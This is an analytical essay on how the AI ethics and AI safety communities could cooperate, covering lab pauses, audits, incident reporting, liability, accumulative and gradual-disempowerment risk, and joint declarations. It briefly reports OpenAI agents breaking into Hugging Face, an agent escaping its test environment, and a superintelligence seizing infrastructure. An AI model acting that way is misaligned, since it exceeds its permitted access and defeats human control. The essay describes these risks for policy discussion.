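Local opposition to data centres has so far moved work only short distances. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing the site of a large data centre called Project Blue. The developer kept the site, which remained under the county's authority, and changed the design to use less water for cooling. In June 2025 the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, threatened to sue xAI over the gas turbines at its data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. xAI put turbines for its next Memphis data centre just across the state line in Mississippi, though it may have had other reasons for choosing that site. Neither campaign sent any work to China, and there is no sign that either delayed a frontier model.

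Copyright law has a similar gap. Getty Images sued Stability AI in London for training an image generator on its photographs, but dropped that part of the case in 2025 because it lacked evidence that the training had happened in Britain. Strict copyright rules in one country might therefore move training abroad without preventing it.

AI labs' own decisions have slowed them more than any ethics campaign has. In August 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its training. In September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the speed of progress, and international cooperation. Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing. Later that month OpenAI paused further training in which its most capable models use tools, until it had better safeguards.

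These executives have a lot to gain from speed, so their support for a slower pace is evidence that delay can be useful. But they asked for a coordinated slowdown among the most advanced developers, which is very different from campaigners obstructing AI wherever they can. Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need a coordinated slowdown. Google announced its next flagship model within a week of OpenAI's September pause. It must have been preparing the model for months, so the announcement was hardly a response to the pause, but one company's pause plainly doesn't stop the others.

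The ethics community's attempts to slow AI have been too weak to test either side's prediction. Because they have had little effect, there is equally good reason to doubt that they have put China ahead and that they have given safety researchers much more time.

### Policies both communities can support

Other proposals could reduce risk without slowing AI much. Arnold and Toner (2024), in *AI Regulation’s Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*, named several that the ethics and safety communities could each support for their own reasons. Both researchers worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and Helen Toner had been on OpenAI's board. They thought the quarrel between "doomers" and "ethicists" was helping to leave technology lobbyists with little opposition. If they were right, both communities are partly responsible for the failure to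 pass AI laws.

Independent audits could catch a dangerous capability that a developer has missed or chosen not to disclose. Arnold and Toner suggest that federal agencies should buy at least some AI systems only after an outside auditor has certified them, and that a public board should supervise the auditors, as one already does for accountants. Ethics researchers were campaigning for independent audits before most safety groups. In *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Sasha Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini called for mandatory independent audits, publication of the findings and possibly an accreditation system. Frontier audits would need different specialists, because expertise in comparing hiring rates doesn't qualify someone to judge whether a model would help make a pathogen. But they could use the same rules on access, independence and disclosure.

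*Who Audits the Auditors?* also recommended standardized reporting of harm. Volunteers already collect news of AI incidents, and Arnold and Toner want a government-funded public system with powers to investigate, like those in aviation. The two communities might disagree over what should trigger a report. A person wrongly arrested because of facial recognition needs a system that records harm to individuals. To prevent a catastrophe, regulators also need to hear about failures that hurt nobody, such as an agent escaping its test environment, because the first such failure to cause harm might hurt a great many people.

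Employees are often the first to know about such failures, and whistleblower protection makes it safer for them to speak. Gebru publicly called for legal protection for AI ethics researchers in December 2020, days before she lost her job at Google in a dispute over the parrots paper. The safety community began calling for whistleblower protection in 2024, when it emerged that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise the company. Kokotajlo refused to sign. He and other current and former AI company employees then published an open letter, endorsed by Bengio and Hinton, demanding a right to warn the public. A law that protects only reports of illegal conduct would be of limited use to either group, because much of what worries them is legal.

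Liability gives a developer a financial reason to prevent harm even before a regulator has worked out how to prevent it. Arnold and Toner found broad agreement that developers of unreasonably risky AI should pay for the damage. Gebru wants courts to apply existing law to AI companies. In 2025, after the European Commission announced that it would withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive, consumer and digital rights groups asked it to write new rules.

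Liability works better against ordinary harm than against catastrophe. A company worth $100 billion that causes $10 trillion of damage can pay at most 1% of it, so liability gives it far too little reason to be careful. After an extinction, nobody would be left to sue. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed a partial remedy, in which courts would award extra damages when a company causes a small harm that could easily have been a disaster, to reflect that larger risk.

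All of these measures depend on officials who understand the technology. Arnold and Toner recommend higher public salaries, faster hiring and much more investment in the science of measuring AI, since existing tests are crude and companies can pick the most flattering results. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission recruited three members of the ethics community, Whittaker, Kak and West of AI Now, as advisers. Their expertise was in corporate power and consumer harm, but testing frontier models also requires virologists and security engineers.

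Ethics groups have campaigned for most of these policies and for legal protection for outside testers. Whether the policies lower existential risk depends on what they require. An audit requirement might reduce the risk of loss of control if it covers frontier models and lets auditors examine them before release, but not if it covers only hiring software.

### A catastrophe made of smaller harms

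Much of the ethics agenda has no obvious connection with frontier models. In 2023 Hinton told CNN that his worries differed from Gebru's, which he did not consider "existentially serious". Kasirzadeh (2024) argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that this separation is a mistake, because harms of the kind Gebru studies could add up to an existential catastrophe.

Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive from accumulative catastrophes. In a decisive catastrophe, the kind people usually fear, a superintelligent system with the wrong goal takes control of computers, factories and power supplies, and humanity abruptly dies out or permanently loses its prospects. In an accumulative catastrophe, many lesser harms weaken society over years, until a shock it could once have survived destroys it.

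Kasirzadeh's example takes place in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% own more than 70% of the world's wealth. Governments watch everyone, and people can no longer tell real recordings from fakes. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash and riots break out. Governments struggle to coordinate a response because each faces a crisis at home and infrastructure is failing everywhere. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover. Kasirzadeh calls the scenario MISTER, after the harms it combines: manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement.

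A simple model shows how much reducing one of these harms could matter. Suppose each of the five has an even chance of becoming severe before the blackout, independently of the others, and civilisation collapses if at least four are severe. The chance of collapse is 6 in 32, or about 19%. Now suppose privacy campaigners keep surveillance from becoming severe. Collapse would then require all four other harms to become severe, which has a 1 in 16 chance, or about 6%. The campaign would have cut the risk by two thirds without any change to frontier models. If severe surveillance also made the other harms more likely, as Kasirzadeh expects, the reduction would be even larger.

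The same campaign would do very little to prevent a decisive catastrophe. A ban on police facial recognition doesn't change a superintelligence's goals or keep it away from computers. Action against concentrated corporate power might help somewhat if it made the companies building such a system more accountable. Protection against manipulation would help if the system needed to persuade people to carry out its plans.

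An obvious objection to the accumulative argument is that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. That is good evidence that shocks spread quickly. But an existential catastrophe has to be permanent, and the world recovered from COVID-19, so the pandemic is poor evidence that societies can't recover from such shocks.

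Kasirzadeh also leaves open where the critical threshold lies. Without some way to measure how close society is to it, no one can show whether a particular privacy law made collapse less likely. She proposes to work on this with computer simulations and by having regulators monitor different sectors and share their data. She also wants central controls on advanced AI, including international monitoring, because she thinks both kinds of catastrophe are possible.

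Part of her scenario is already on the safety community's agenda. Under insecurity she includes engineered pathogens and attacks on power grids, which frontier safety laws address. Without those threats, her scenario describes a poorer, more unequal and more closely watched society, which would be terrible but might well survive.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes an existential catastrophe that could happen without a collapse. Governments and companies have to take some account of ordinary people because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI could do everything people do for them at lower cost, those institutions might run smoothly while serving human interests less and less. Without any AI system rebelling or any single breakthrough, people would gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state until they had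 too little left to reverse the process.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) sets out the economic part step by step. Capable AI comes into wide use, employers replace people with it, and people without paid work can't afford what they need to live. Testing a model before release would not prevent this, because the model could be working as its developer intended. Much of the protection would have to come after release, from controls on how society adopts AI and from ensuring that people's basic needs are met. Unions and ethics groups have more experience with this work than people who test models for dangerous capabilities do.

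Not all ethics proposals would lower existential risk. A right to have a human reconsider automated decisions preserves some human influence, but bias audits might reduce it. An employer nervous about letting software choose staff may feel safe doing so once an auditor has approved the software, so a successful campaign for fair automation could speed up the transfer of decisions to machines.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh's theory and that of Kulveit and colleagues both treat society as too passive. He writes that they describe feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that slows a trend, as when people notice what is happening to them, argue about what it means, organise and fight back. He cites the historian Alex Roland, who says that a technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

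This is a good objection to any claim that disempowerment is inevitable, but Kulveit and colleagues think regulation, international coordination and deliberate efforts to strengthen human influence could prevent it. Resistance may also come too late. Strikes work because employers need workers, and on Kulveit and colleagues' account, people would be losing the power that gives them. Jedlička expects that fear of superintelligence could cause major social conflict before anyone builds it, and he doesn't assume that resistance would be peaceful or successful.

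The ethics community's campaigns against surveillance, exploitation and unaccountable companies are examples of the feedback he says the theories omit. If he is right about resistance, these campaigns would lower the risk of gradual disempowerment even when they fail to get a law passed, provided they keep people organised and willing to object.

Someone who expects superintelligence within a few years has a different reason to give both theories little weight. A decisive catastrophe could come before slow harms have time to accumulate. That person might accept every step of Kasirzadeh's argument and still put frontier safety ahead of privacy. Someone who expects AI to develop over decades has much more reason to work on surveillance and jobs now.

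### Joint declarations

The two communities have defended state laws against preemption together, and they have also signed some of the same appeals. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, published an open letter, the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in". The second condition is close to ethics scholars' old demand that a few technology executives should not decide the future for everyone else. The institute says the statement has since gathered more than 130,000 signatures.

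The best-known supporters of the 2025 call to ban superintelligence did not come from the ethics community. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) named Hinton, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* added the businessman Richard Branson, the former national security adviser Susan Rice and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. But 5,000 of the signatures came through a petition by Ekō, a group that campaigns against corporate power, so some of the support came from people with concerns like those of the ethics community. The Decoder notes that the 2023 letter had no effect on the industry's pace, and a signature on the 2025 call is equally weak evidence of reduced risk.

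Other declarations have attracted leading ethics figures. Kate Crawford, who founded AI Now with Whittaker and wrote *Atlas of AI*, a book about the labour and natural resources behind AI, joined Bengio in signing a declaration from The Elders, a group of former world leaders. Whittaker has been less willing to join in. When AI executives and scientists warned of extinction in a one-sentence statement in 2023, she mocked it as technology leaders overpromising their product, according to AI Now Institute's *AI risks leading humanity to extinction, experts warn*.

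AI 2030 has the widest mix of supporters. It is a set of demands from Encode, the group that sponsored California's frontier safety bills. Its supporters include Maya Wiley, who leads a national coalition of civil rights organisations, and Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy. Kokotajlo and Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, also signed it.
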